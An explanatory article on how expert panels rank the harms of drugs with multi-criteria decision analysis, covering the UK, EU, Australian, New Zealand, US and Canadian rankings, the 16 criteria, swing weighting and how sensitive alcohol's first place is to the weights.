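# Ranking harms by expert scoring, and whether AI can be placed among other risks to society

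## What a harm ranking is

A harm ranking lists hazards in order of how much damage each one does, as judged by a stated procedure. Health researchers have ranked drugs this way, governments rank possible emergencies, and some researchers have tried to place artificial intelligence on such lists.

Placing AI in a harm ranking means judging whether a particular use of it, such as making fake videos for fraud, does more damage than alcohol, road traffic or a pandemic. Alcohol causes liver disease, damages marriages and makes people miss work. Road traffic does most of its harm through sudden injury. A pandemic virus may do nothing for decades and then kill millions of people in two years. Fake videos cost their victims money and also make everyone else less sure of what they see, which is harder to count. These kinds of damage have no common measure. Ranking them requires deciding which of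 them count, over what period and for whom, and how much of one equals a given amount of another. Ranking AI also requires deciding which use to assess, because the word covers thousands of different uses, while alcohol is one substance.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a thing, activity or event that can cause harm. Harm is the damage itself. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. For example, whisky is a hazard, cirrhosis is a harm, and a drinker's risk depends on both the chance of cirrhosis and how bad it is. The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, defines risk in the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). The British Medical Association, however, has used "risk" to mean the probability alone (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010, *Drug harms in the UK*).

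Some harm is already happening and some may happen later. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, separates the two in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). It uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm, a narrower use of "hazard" than the ordinary one. Researchers can count actual harm, at least in principle, but have to forecast potential harm.

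The same hazards can defensibly be ranked in different orders, depending on what question the ranking is meant to answer. In an invented example, one hazard kills 10,000 people every year, and another has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 10,000 expected deaths a year for both, so they rank equally on that measure. Yet the second hazard has about a 90% chance of causing no deaths in any given decade, and a ranking based on that decade's records would then put it at the bottom. Someone who thinks a million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over a century, because hospitals and governments would fail under them, would put it at the top.

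### Harm to one user and harm to a population

A second distinction is between the harm something does to each person exposed to it and the total harm it does to a population. *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011) illustrates this with meteorites, which do terrible harm to anyone they hit but cause very few deaths. Similarly, cyanide is worse than alcohol for the person who swallows it, but alcohol is a much larger problem for society. As a first approximation, the total harm to a population is the harm per use multiplied by the extent of use, whether the analyst counts users, doses or binges.

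It is only an approximation, because danger also deters use. If a drug became twice as harmful and two thirds of its users gave it up, total harm would fall by a third. Caulkins and colleagues note that harm per use and total harm can therefore move in opposite directions.

They use tobacco and GHB, a sedative that some people take at parties, to show what goes wrong when a ranking mixes harm per user with total harm. The British panel behind the 2010 study judged the two drugs about equally harmful to the individual user. But the United Kingdom had some 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users, so tobacco's total harm to users was about 170 times greater.

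*The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) used scores from a panel of 25 experts to rank 22 drugs in two ways. The first ranking counted harm to users as the harm to one average user. The second, a supplementary analysis, multiplied the scores for harm to users by the number of people who take each drug. Both rankings included harm to other people.

| Place | Harm to one average user | Harm to users multiplied by prevalence |
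|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alcohol | Alcohol |
| 2 | Crystal methamphetamine | Cigarettes |
| 3 | Heroin | Crystal methamphetamine |
| 4 | Fentanyls | Cannabis |
| 5 | Cigarettes | Heroin |

The ranking changes without any new information about the drugs themselves. Alcohol keeps its place, but cigarettes climb from fifth to second, cannabis enters the top five, and the fentanyls, which were very dangerous but rare in Australia at the time, drop out.

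Other panels have handled this differently. A Dutch group rated harm to individuals and harm to the population separately, according to Dubljević (2018) in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*. In *Drug harms in Canada* (2026), Crépault, Russell and colleagues describe a panel that agreed beforehand to score total harm throughout. It gave alcohol 79 points out of 100, tobacco 45 and illicitly made opioids 33. An American panel, described by Broman and colleagues (2026) in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*, ranked fentanyl first, with 90. Its members had to combine the harm to each person and the number of people harmed in a single score. Some proposed a separate criterion for each, but the facilitator explained that earlier panels had used both factors to define harm. Readers therefore can't tell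 how much of fentanyl's 90 comes from its deadliness and how much from how widely it is used, and the American 90 and the Canadian 79 don't measure quite the same thing.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Rankings usually come with numbers, and what one may do with the numbers depends on the kind of scale.

An ordinal scale shows the order of items but not how far apart they are. The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, with Schedule I for those the law treats as most dangerous. To compare the schedules with their panel's scores, Broman and colleagues gave Schedule I drugs 5 points, Schedule II drugs 4, and so on down to 0 for unscheduled drugs. The points preserve the order, but the law gives no basis for concluding from them that a Schedule I drug is 25% worse than a Schedule II drug.

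On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is set by convention. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so an average makes sense, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero. Deaths and money are measured on ratio scales, so 50 is half as much as 100.

People often add up ordinal scores, but this can put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose two hazards are rated on two criteria, with 0 for no harm, 1 for some, 2 for moderate and 3 for extreme. Hazard A gets a 3 and a 0, and hazard B gets two 2s, so B ranks as more harmful, by 4 to 3. But if both criteria count deaths, and the raters meant about 100 deaths by "moderate" and 10,000 by "extreme", then A kills about 10,000 people and B about 200. The ranking is wrong even though every rating was right, because adding the ratings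 gives the step from moderate to extreme the same weight as the step from none to some.

Ratio scales solve this problem only within a single criterion. To add deaths to financial losses, someone must first decide how much money a death is worth, and combining any other two kinds of harm requires a similar judgement.

### Three families of method

In the first family, a panel of experts scores every item on several criteria, such as mortality, crime and economic cost. In the fuller version, multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the panel also gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Planners have also used MCDA for problems unrelated to drugs, such as the disposal of nuclear waste. It can include harms that no one has counted, such as the damage to a family, because the experts supply a judgment where data are missing, but the ranking then depends a good deal on their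 judgments. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises British ministers, acknowledged in its *Consideration of the use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2010) that evidence can show how much harm a drug does, but not whether drug-related crime matters more or less than drug-related death.

The second family is risk matrices, which are grids with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. An assessor takes a hazard, such as a flood or power failure, picks a band on each side and reads the priority, often a colour, from the cell where the two meet. This method suits events that have not happened yet or happen too rarely for useful statistics. It also takes far less work than a panel with sixteen criteria. But the bands are often ordinal, so multiplying their numbers creates the same problem as adding ordinal scores.

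The third approach converts every harm into one unit. Health researchers use deaths or the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Economists use money. Bonomo and colleagues note that studies of what drugs cost a country put a price on policing, courts, health care, lost productivity and road accidents. The result is on a ratio scale, so sums and comparisons such as "twice as much" are legitimate. However, harms that can't be converted are left out, and the conversion rates are value judgments too. Crépault and colleagues cite a yearly toll from drug use in Canada of about 74,000 deaths and nearly 50 billion Canadian dollars. Combining these into one figure would require putting a price on a death.

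### What a ranking is for

A government with a limited budget may want a ranking to set priorities. Total harm to the population is the natural measure for that purpose, and a common, moderately harmful product will often rank above a rare and deadly one.

Rankings are also used to classify things in law. British drug law has three classes, A to C, which fix the penalties for possession and supply. The AI Act similarly sets stricter rules for AI applications that pose higher risks, according to *Risk levels*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The page lists spam filters and computer games among the applications that face minimal rules or none. But legal status changes how much harm a thing does, by changing how many people use it and how they get it. Caulkins and colleagues therefore argue that a legislator needs to know how harm would change if the law did.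 A list of present harms would be enough only for someone who could make one substance's harms vanish.

The third purpose is to inform the public. Someone deciding whether to try a drug wants to know its harm per use, and national totals are of little help. Caulkins and colleagues, who are severe critics of harm rankings in general, do not object in principle to a single score for this purpose.

One list can therefore hardly serve all three. The ACMD expected the weights on the criteria to change with the task, and gave allocating money and designing a legal framework as two tasks that would need different weights. David Nutt, the psychopharmacologist who led the British drug rankings, similarly told Imperial College London, in *Alcohol most harmful drug based on multicriteria analysis* (2010), that the shape of a new classification would depend on whether the aim was to reduce harm to users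 or to others.

### The UK drug scale of 2007

Much of the present practice goes back to a 2007 attempt to rank drugs, *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs*, by Nutt, King and colleagues. They thought the British drug classes had developed unsystematically, with little scientific basis, and proposed a procedure that anyone could inspect. It used nine criteria in three groups: physical harm (acute, chronic and from injecting), dependence (intensity of pleasure, psychological dependence and physical dependence) and social harm (intoxication, health-care costs and other social harms). Experts rated each drug from 0 (no risk) to 3 (extreme risk) on every criterion, and the drug's score was the plain average of its nine ratings.

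Two groups of experts rated the substances. A questionnaire on 14 substances went to 77 addiction psychiatrists, and 29 replied. A more mixed group, including chemists, pharmacologists, forensic scientists and police, scored 20 substances over four meetings of eight to 16 people. They first scored alone, then saw everyone's scores, discussed the outlying ones and could change their own. This procedure is based on the Delphi study, in which anonymous experts answer a survey in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's, but these experts met in person.

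The two groups broadly agreed. In the second group's ranking, heroin came first, with an average score of about 2.8, and khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, came last with 0.8. Alcohol was fifth and tobacco ninth. LSD and ecstasy, both in class A, came fourteenth and eighteenth. There was no significant correlation between a drug's legal class and its score.

The method's weak point was that it averaged the marks for different kinds of harm. Tobacco received 2.9 for chronic harm, the highest of all 20 substances, but only 0.9 for acute harm and 0 for injection, so its average for physical harm was 1.24. Ketamine, an anaesthetic, averaged 2.00, though none of its three marks was above 2.1. Smoking can take up to ten years off a life, so tobacco's lower average may well seem odd. Nutt and colleagues also found it odd, and conceded that their method might not deal properly with a substance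 that is extremely harmful in only one respect. They suggested unequal weights or MCDA as possible remedies.

The way a missing rating is treated can change a drug's rank. The published table gives alcohol no rating for injection, which does not apply to it. Alcohol's average for physical harm, 1.40, is close to the sum of its other two ratings, 1.9 and 2.4, divided by three, as though the blank were a zero. Dividing by two gives 2.15, which would raise alcohol from fifth place to roughly level with barbiturates in third.

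In a letter in reply, *Assessing drug-related harm*, Murphy feared that the panel had underestimated the harm of ecstasy, since researchers had found memory deficits in some users two and a half years after their last dose. According to Dubljević, the psychologist Andrew Parrott objected to the low scores for ecstasy and khat. Dubljević thinks the experts probably knew too little about what these drugs do. In 2010, Nutt and colleagues admitted that the earlier paper had used "harm" and "risk" interchangeably, so some raters may have judged how bad an effect was and others how probable it was.

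The method changed mainly because of two complaints, about the choice of its nine criteria and its lack of weights. In 2009 the ACMD met to redesign it from first principles, guided by specialists in decision analysis. Its members replaced the nine criteria with 16, of which nine covered harm to users and seven covered harm to others. They replaced the four-point ratings with scores from 0 to 100, where 50 was meant to represent half as much harm as 100. They also adopted swing weights, which depend on how much the difference between no harm and the worst drug on each criterion matters. The council published no ranking, but a separate panel of experts used the new design to score 20 drugs in June 2010.

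## How expert panels score the harms of drugs

According to Dubljević, the experts who met in June 2010 belonged to the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which Nutt had founded in the United Kingdom. Nutt and colleagues state that the committee's members, including two invited specialists, scored 20 drugs in a one-day workshop. The number of participants is less clear because the published article does not give it. Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, therefore took their figure of 15 from Wikipedia.

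### The 16 criteria

The panel worked with the criteria that the ACMD had drawn up in 2009. The council's definitions, in shortened form, are as follows.

| Harm to | Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Drug-specific mortality | How close a normal dose is to a lethal one |
| Users | Drug-related mortality | Other ways the drug shortens life, such as road accidents, lung cancer and suicide |
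| Users | Drug-specific damage | Direct damage to the body, such as cirrhosis, strokes and seizures |
| Users | Drug-related damage | Indirect damage, such as infections from needles, or self-harm |
| Users | Dependence | The urge to continue despite bad consequences |
| Users | Drug-specific impairment of mental functioning | Intoxication, or psychosis from amphetamines |
| Users | Drug-related impairment of mental functioning | Mood disorders that follow from drug use or a user's way of life |
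| Users | Loss of tangibles | Income, housing, job, education, a clean criminal record |
| Users | Loss of relationships | Family and friends |
| Others | Injury | Violence, traffic accidents, harm to a foetus |
| Others | Crime | Theft and similar crime, apart from possessing or supplying the drug |
| Others | Environmental damage | Toxic waste from drug factories, discarded needles |
| Others | Family adversities | Family breakdown, child neglect, money troubles |
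| Others | International damage | Deforestation, destabilised countries, international crime |
| Others | Economic cost | Health care, police, prisons, lost productivity |
| Others | Community | Loss of social cohesion and of a neighbourhood's reputation |

"Drug-specific" harm comes from the substance itself, while "drug-related" harm comes from the circumstances of its use, such as a shared needle. Less obviously, lung cancer counts as drug-related mortality, because the ACMD used "drug-specific mortality" only for the danger of the dose itself.

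The council wanted the list to cover every important harm without counting any harm twice. A panel also had to be able to score a drug on one criterion without knowing its score on another, since otherwise adding the scores would make little sense. The council concluded that its list met these conditions, but that is debatable because its definition of economic cost includes the cost of crime. A burglary to pay for heroin can therefore raise heroin's score on both crime and economic cost.

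The list also mixes harm per user with total harm. The ACMD intended the criteria for harm to users to measure how badly a drug affects an individual, but many of the criteria for harm to others depend on how many people use the drug.

### Scoring from 0 to 100

On each criterion, the panel gives 100 points to the most harmful drug on its list, 0 to any drug that does no harm of that kind, and scores in between to the rest. Broman and colleagues describe how this worked at their American workshop in July 2024, which followed the British method. The facilitator, Lawrence Phillips, a co-author of the 2010 study, began each criterion by asking which drug was worst. The members then argued about the other drugs, using research data and their own experience, and often moved away from the first number suggested. If the remaining differences were within five points either way, Phillips proposed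 taking the median. This produces one agreed score for each drug on each criterion, so readers cannot see how far apart the members were.

The experts are supposed to score drugs in proportion to their harm. The American panel gave fentanyl 100 and prescription opioids 50 on drug-specific mortality, meaning that it judged fentanyl twice as harmful on that criterion. The ACMD reasoned that the scores can be treated as a ratio scale because zero means no harm.

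Besides having a true zero, the scale must be spaced so that each extra point the experts give a drug means the same extra amount of harm anywhere on it. This is at least imaginable for deaths, since half as many deaths is a definite quantity. It is much harder to say what half as much loss of relationships would be, or to show that a panel had got it wrong.

Even where someone has measured a harm, the panel has to decide how to turn the measurement into points, using a rule that specialists in MCDA call a value function. For drug-specific mortality, the ACMD proposed giving 100 points to a drug whose lethal dose is three times the normal dose, and 50 to one whose lethal dose is ten times the normal dose. Dividing the normal dose by the lethal dose gives 1/3 for the first drug and 1/10 for the second. Points in proportion to these fractions would give the second drug 30. By choosing 50 instead,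 the council treated the increase from 0 to 1/10 as being as bad as the larger increase from 1/10 to 1/3.

The council acknowledged that this was a value judgment and that the scale might need to be reconsidered. Its members also seem to have misread their own curve. They wrote that harm increases more in the upper half of the scale, which would be true only if the fraction itself were the measure of harm. If the points measure harm in equal steps, as the method requires, harm rises faster at the start.

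The panels also work quickly. The British panel had to give 320 scores, for 20 drugs on 16 criteria. An eight-hour day without breaks would leave 90 seconds for each, and the panel had to weight the criteria as well. The American panel had two days for 342 scores. Many scores probably needed no discussion, but some questions, such as how much a drug damages communities compared with other drugs, could occupy a researcher for years.

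As a safeguard, panels check their scores for consistency, which the ACMD called an essential part of proper scoring. The panel reviews all the scores on one criterion to see whether they are right relative to one another. The American organisers also sent members the preliminary results after the workshop, and no scores changed. Such checks can catch slips, but they only compare a panel's judgments with one another.

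Once the panel has weighted and added the scores, a drug would total 100 only if it were the worst on every criterion.

### The British results

Alcohol scored highest for harm, with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. ChemistryViews, an online chemistry magazine, lists the scores that make up these totals. Alcohol's score for harm to users is its total minus its score for harm to others.

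| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Crack did the most harm to its users, ahead of heroin and methamphetamine (32). Alcohol ranked fourth by that measure but first overall because of its harm to others, which made up almost two thirds of its total score and was more than twice as high as heroin's. Its ranking above heroin therefore depends on counting harm to others, and partly on the large number of people who drink. The drugs at the bottom of the list were LSD, magic mushrooms and buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe for heroin dependence.

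The totals were almost unrelated to the drugs' British legal classes, with a correlation of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation). Broman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between their panel's totals and the American schedules. Ecstasy, LSD, magic mushrooms and ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic plant brew, were among the five lowest-ranked drugs, yet all four are in Schedule I, which is supposed to hold the most dangerous drugs. Some mismatch was likely, though, because the schedules also depend on whether a drug has an accepted medical use, which the panel did not score.

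### Checks against outside data

Because a panel can be consistent and still be wrong, the 2010 study compared some of its scores with figures from other sources. Lethality scores correlated at 0.66 with a ratio based on lethal doses. For five drugs, dependence scores correlated at 0.95 with rates of dependence in a survey. Mortality scores, also for five drugs, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with death statistics.

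The first of these results, a correlation of 0.66, means that one set of figures accounts for about 44% of the variation in the other. That is modest for a criterion that the ACMD had defined by a ratio of doses.

The other correlations are very high, but they are based on only five drugs. Suppose that five drugs kill 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 people per 100,000 users, and that a panel scores them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100. The panel has put the first four in reverse order, but the correlation is still above 0.99 because the fifth drug is so far from the others. Correlations like this are good evidence that a panel can recognise an exceptionally deadly drug, but much weaker evidence that it can rank the rest.

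All these checks concern death and dependence, which are harms to users. There was no similar check for bodily damage short of death, mental impairment, the loss of jobs and relationships, or any of the seven criteria for harm to others. So 46 of alcohol's 72 points, including all of its lead over heroin, come from criteria that nobody had tested against outside data. Researchers could at least use partial statistics to check the scores for crime and economic cost, but it is hard to think of a figure that could be used to check the scores for damage to a community's cohesion and reputation. The ACMD itself expected that the data would never be fully adequate for all 16 criteria, and that panels would always have to fill the gaps with structured judgment.

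### Repeats in other countries

Panels have since used the method in the European Union, Australia, New Zealand, the United States and Canada. Van Amsterdam, Nutt, Phillips and van den Brink published the European ranking in 2015. Crossin, Cleland and colleagues published the New Zealand ranking in 2023, in *The New Zealand drug harms ranking study*. The numbers in brackets are total scores.

| Panel | Experts | Drugs | Criteria | Most harmful drugs, in order |
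|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010 | 15 | 20 | 16 | Alcohol (72), heroin (55), crack (54) |
| EU, 2015 | 40 | 20 | 16 | Alcohol, heroin, crack |
| Australia, 2019 | 25 | 22 | 16 | Alcohol, crystal methamphetamine (66), heroin, fentanyls, cigarettes |
| New Zealand, 2023 | 23 | 23 | 17 | Alcohol, methamphetamine, synthetic cannabinoids, tobacco, non-prescription opioids |
| United States, 2026 | 17 | 19 | 18 | Fentanyl (90), methamphetamine (84), crack (83), heroin (82), alcohol (73) |
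| Canada, 2026 | 20 | 16 | 16 | Alcohol (79), tobacco (45), non-prescription opioids (33), cocaine (19), methamphetamine (19) |

Alcohol ranks first everywhere except in the United States, but the ranking below it varies a good deal. Much of this variation comes from differences between drug markets, and fentanyl is the clearest example. Broman and colleagues explain that the British and European panels did not score it because it was not yet a concern. Bonomo and colleagues report that in Australia the fentanyls had the highest part-score for harm to users, 50, but ranked fourth overall because their part-score for harm to others was only 14.

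The New Zealand panel also rated fentanyl as very harmful to the person taking it, but less harmful to others. *A drug harms ranking study for Aotearoa New Zealand* lists this as a limitation. Fentanyl was so rare in the country, and local data so scarce, that the panel may have overlooked the damage it could do to communities. Crossin, the study's lead author, told the New Zealand Drug Foundation, a drug-policy organisation, that fentanyl would probably "move up the ranking very fast" if it became more common.

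The top-ranked drug is already common in the United States. It scored 100 for drug-specific mortality and also did heavy damage through economic cost, crime and family adversities. It would have ranked first even if drug-specific mortality had been given no weight.

Cocaine's ranking also depends on the local market. The New Zealand panel ranked it lower than the British and European panels had because it is scarce and expensive in New Zealand. Crossin explained to the foundation that the typical user there takes it rarely and has other protections in their life. The panel members argued at length about cocaine, tobacco and fentanyl.

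The ranking can also change within one country when the panel considers a different group of people. Eight of the New Zealand experts scored the drugs again for 12- to 17-year-olds. Cannabis ranked sixth for this age group and ninth for the whole population.

Methamphetamine's scores are harder to explain. It ranked second in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Broman and colleagues mention two American epidemics, one in the 2000s and one more recent, which some researchers partly attribute to the shrinking supply of prescription opioids and to fear of fentanyl. Yet the drug scored 84 in the United States and 19 in neighbouring Canada, where the panel met within a few years of the American one.

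The Canadian panel's focus on total harm explains part of the gap, since it left rarer drugs far behind alcohol and tobacco. But the American panel was also supposed to consider the number of users. The United States has far more drinkers than methamphetamine users, so alcohol's lower score suggests that the American experts thought more about how badly a drug affects each user than about how many people use it.

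Scores from different panels are not on a common scale because each panel gives 100 points to the worst drug on its own list. A 50 for mortality therefore means more danger on a list that includes fentanyl than on one that does not. The weights are meant to correct for this within a panel, but nothing corrects for it between panels.

With that reservation, alcohol's total was almost the same from the British panel (72) as from the American one (73). Alcohol fell from first place to fifth because the Americans gave much higher totals to heroin (82, against 55 in Britain) and crack (83, against 54). The Americans judged every drug except cannabis to be more harmful to its users than to other people, whereas the British panel had judged alcohol to be more harmful to other people.

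The American panel also added two criteria to the British list, withdrawal and legal consequences. Legal consequences include criminal records, imprisonment and stigma, so a legal product is bound to do relatively well on that criterion. The New Zealand panel merged the British list's two criteria for mental impairment and added spiritual harm and harm across generations to reflect a Māori view of the world. The researchers had planned to use the two new criteria only for a separate ranking of harm to Māori, but the panel found them useful for everyone.

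Alcohol ranked first in New Zealand. Crossin writes that the panel judged the harm from typical use by one person, and that alcohol's rank was not due to its being the most widely used drug. Alcohol scored high on many of the 17 criteria, and drug-related mortality and community damage contributed most to its score. But it's hard to see how anyone could judge the damage a single typical drinker does to a community without thinking of how many drinkers there are.

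Sources also disagree about how alcohol ranked for harm to users alone. A University of Otago press release suggests that it came first on that measure as well as on harm to others, but Näslund and colleagues put it fourth, behind synthetic cannabinoids among others. They also rank cannabis sixth for the whole population, while Crossin ranks it ninth. Näslund and colleagues took or estimated their ranks from the published charts, so their ranks for New Zealand, including the fifth place in the table above, are best treated as approximate.

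### How independent the repeats are

For the drugs the lists shared, the American totals correlated at 0.87 with the British totals, 0.85 with the European, 0.89 with the Australian and 0.72 with the New Zealand totals. Broman and colleagues regard this agreement, which now involves more than 100 experts, as evidence that the findings are valid.

The panels agree, but only roughly. The British and American results had a correlation of 0.87 even though the two panels disagreed about which drug was most harmful. Most of the agreement probably comes from the wide gap between drugs such as heroin and crack, which every panel that scored them placed near the top, and hallucinogens such as LSD, which every panel placed near the bottom.

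The repeats would also be more convincing if different people had carried them out with different methods. Dubljević points out that most reused the British criteria with minor changes. Näslund and colleagues note that one senior author, whom the author lists show to be Nutt, took part in the 2007 study and the next four, and they think this likely contributed to the studies' consistency. Nutt, Phillips and Crossin also co-wrote the paper reporting the Canadian ranking with Crépault and others.

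Phillips was an author of the American study, though Nutt was not. The organisers paid Phillips $10,000 to facilitate the workshop, analyse the results and write the first draft of the results. He also told the members how earlier panels had defined harm. The experts started from the British criteria, their facilitator had worked on the British study, and many of them had probably seen its ranking, though there is no sign that anyone steered the scores.

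Evidence from outside this circle is more mixed. In Germany, *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2020) used questionnaires instead of a facilitated group discussion. In its main survey, 101 specialists in addiction medicine ranked alcohol fourth most harmful, after crack, methamphetamine and heroin. The overall correlation with the European panel was 0.73. The German specialists judged alcohol, nicotine and cannabis less harmful than that panel had, and ecstasy and magic mushrooms more harmful.

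*A new index challenges common beliefs about drug use and harm* (Wilkins, Rychert and colleagues, 2025) used reports from drug users themselves, taken from more than 4,800 anonymous responses to a national survey in New Zealand. Respondents said whether alcohol or drugs had harmed them in the past six months in any of 12 areas of life, such as health, money and relationships. They then rated the harm at one of four levels of seriousness and named the drugs responsible. Heroin and morphine, methamphetamine and GHB had the highest average scores, and alcohol came sixth.

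Wilkins and Rychert co-authored the New Zealand panel study but now criticise harm rankings that rely on small, select panels. Their own index has different gaps. It largely misses illnesses that develop slowly, such as those caused by smoking, and it does not yet weight the different kinds of harm. Some of its scores rest on only a few respondents, and the survey cannot include people who have died of an overdose. The index measures the risk to individual users, so alcohol's sixth place does not contradict the claim that alcohol does the most harm to society as a whole.

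Näslund and colleagues compared the panels' rankings with ratings from 110 final-year medical students in Sweden, surveyed in autumn 2023, and from ChatGPT-4. The students and ChatGPT answered the same questionnaire about how much 28 substances harm their users, and both put heroin, crack and fentanyl at the top. ChatGPT rated alcohol level with amphetamines in fifth place, close to the panels' view, while the students put it tenth. Näslund and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's answers may come from the panels' own published rankings, so its agreement with the panels adds little support for those rankings.

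The students are a better test, although they rated their own knowledge of drug harms at only 5.8 out of 10. They too put alcohol first when they were asked about harm to society instead of harm to users, with the list changed to seven broad classes of drug that didn't include tobacco.

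## How criteria are weighted and what the weights decide

After a panel has scored every drug on all 16 criteria, it has to give each criterion a weight before it can rank the drugs. If one drug breaks up more families and another kills more of its users, the panel uses the weights to set how much family breakdown is as bad as a given loss of life.

### The additive model

A drug's total is the weighted sum of its scores:

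*S*ᵢ = *w*₁*s*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*s*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ᵢₙ

Here *S*ᵢ is the total for drug *i*, *s*ᵢ₁ is that drug's score from 0 to 100 on the first criterion, *w*₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and *n* is the number of criteria. The weights add up to 1, so no total can exceed 100.

The same weighted sum works for groups of criteria. Caulkins and colleagues write the 2010 British totals as 0.46 times harm to users plus 0.54 times harm to others. Tobacco scored 37 for harm to users and 17 for harm to others, so its total is 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 17, or about 26, which matches the published figure.

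The arithmetic is easy. It is harder to say what a weight means.

### Swing weights

In the textbook chapter *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) compares weights to exchange rates between currencies, which relate an amount of one to an amount of another. People readily answer when asked how important each criterion is, but Morton calls such questions meaningless. Nobody can say whether saving money matters more than saving lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. But people can say how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives.

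Panels use swing weighting to decide how much each criterion counts. They compare the step from 0 to 100 on one criterion with the step from 0 to 100 on another. For drugs, each step runs from no harm to the harm done by the worst drug on the list for that criterion. Nutt and colleagues had their panel consider both the size of each step and how much the members cared about it.

A criterion that everyone considers important can therefore deserve a low weight. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a British government manual that Phillips co-wrote, gives the example of someone buying a car. The buyer may care a lot about price, but price should hardly affect the choice if the five cars on the shortlist differ by only £200. It should count for more if they differ by £2,000.

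The ACMD explains the same idea with thermometers. The Fahrenheit and Celsius scales both include a range from 0 to 100, but the Celsius range covers a larger change in temperature because 5 Celsius degrees equal 9 Fahrenheit degrees. Weights convert between criteria as that ratio converts between temperature scales, but a panel has to choose its weights, whereas the temperature ratio is fixed.

### Building the 2010 weights

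The British panel first weighted criteria within small clusters of similar ones. Among the four kinds of physical harm to users, the members thought drug-related mortality had the largest swing, so they gave it a weight of 100. They judged the swing in drug-specific mortality to be 80% as large and gave it 80. They weighted the criteria in the other clusters in the same way.

A weight of 100 in one cluster might not equal a weight of 100 in another, so the members next compared the top criteria of different clusters. The ACMD had expected this step to be harder, because it involved weighing physical harm against psychological and social harm. The members then compared the largest swing in harm to users with the largest swing in harm to others. After that, a computer program scaled all the weights proportionally to add up to 1.

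The table gives the published weights as percentages. The last column, calculated from them, gives the size of each swing if economic cost is 100.

| Criterion | Harm to | Weight (%) | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic cost | Others | 12.8 | 100 |
| Injury | Others | 11.5 | 90 |
| Crime | Others | 10.2 | 80 |
| Family adversities | Others | 8.9 | 70 |
| Drug-related mortality | Users | 6.4 | 50 |
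| Dependence | Users | 5.7 | 45 |
| Impairment of mental functioning (two criteria) | Users | 5.7 each | 45 each |
| Drug-specific mortality | Users | 5.1 | 40 |
| Loss of tangibles, loss of relationships | Users | 4.5 each | 35 each |
| Drug-specific damage, drug-related damage | Users | 4.1 each | 32 each |
| Environmental damage, international damage | Others | 3.8 each | 30 each |
| Community | Others | 3.2 | 25 |

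Heroin scored 100 for drug-specific mortality, so this criterion contributed 5.1 of its 55 points.

The two mortality criteria have a combined weight of 11.5, less than economic cost alone. The weights apply only to the swings on this list, so they don't show that the panel valued money above life in general. But because the list mixes harm per user with national totals, the panel had to compare how far one drug shortens a user's life with how much another costs the nation. That comparison has no clear answer unless the number of users is specified.

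A great deal also depends on the final comparison. By then the panel had settled the ratios among the criteria for harm to users and among those for harm to others, and had only to decide how the largest swing in one group compared with the largest in the other. The published weights give economic cost twice the weight of drug-related mortality, and this one ratio produces the split of 46% for users and 54% for others.

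### How far the weights would have to move

Anyone can use the published figures to test how much this split matters. Alcohol received 26 of a possible 46 points for harm to users, which is about 57 on a scale from 0 to 100. It received 46 of a possible 54 for harm to others, or about 85. The same calculation for heroin and crack gives the first two columns of figures below.

| Drug | Harm to users (0–100) | Harm to others (0–100) | Total if users weigh 46% | Total if users weigh 69% |
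|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 57 | 85 | 72 | 65 |
| Heroin | 74 | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| Crack cocaine | 80 | 31 | 54 | 65 |

Let *u* be the weight on harm to users. With unrounded figures, alcohol's total is 56.5*u* + 85.2(1 − *u*), and crack's is 80.4*u* + 31.5(1 − *u*). The totals are equal when 53.7 = 77.6*u*, so *u* is about 0.69. Above that weight, crack ranks first. Nutt and colleagues, who had the unrounded scores, similarly report that the weight on users would have to rise to "nearly 70%".

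They also found that heroin would overtake alcohol only if the weight on either kind of mortality rose by more than 15 percentage points. Tobacco would come first only if the weight on drug-specific damage rose from about 4% to slightly more than 70%. They concluded that the model was "very stable", and that only large changes, or combinations of modest ones, would alter the ranking substantially.

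A rise from 46% to 69% is less extreme than it sounds when expressed as a ratio between two criteria. Suppose the panel had kept all its ratings within each group and changed only its final comparison, between the swings in drug-related mortality and economic cost. If it had judged the two swings equal, harms to users would have had about 63% of the weight, and alcohol would still have come first. If it had judged the mortality swing about a third larger, crack would have drawn level. Plenty of reasonable people might hold that view, so alcohol's first place withstands a fair amount of disagreement about how death compares with expense, but not every ordinary opinion.

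Heroin's second place is much less secure. Based on the rounded figures, crack would overtake it if harm to users received roughly 53% of the total weight, only seven percentage points more than the panel gave it.

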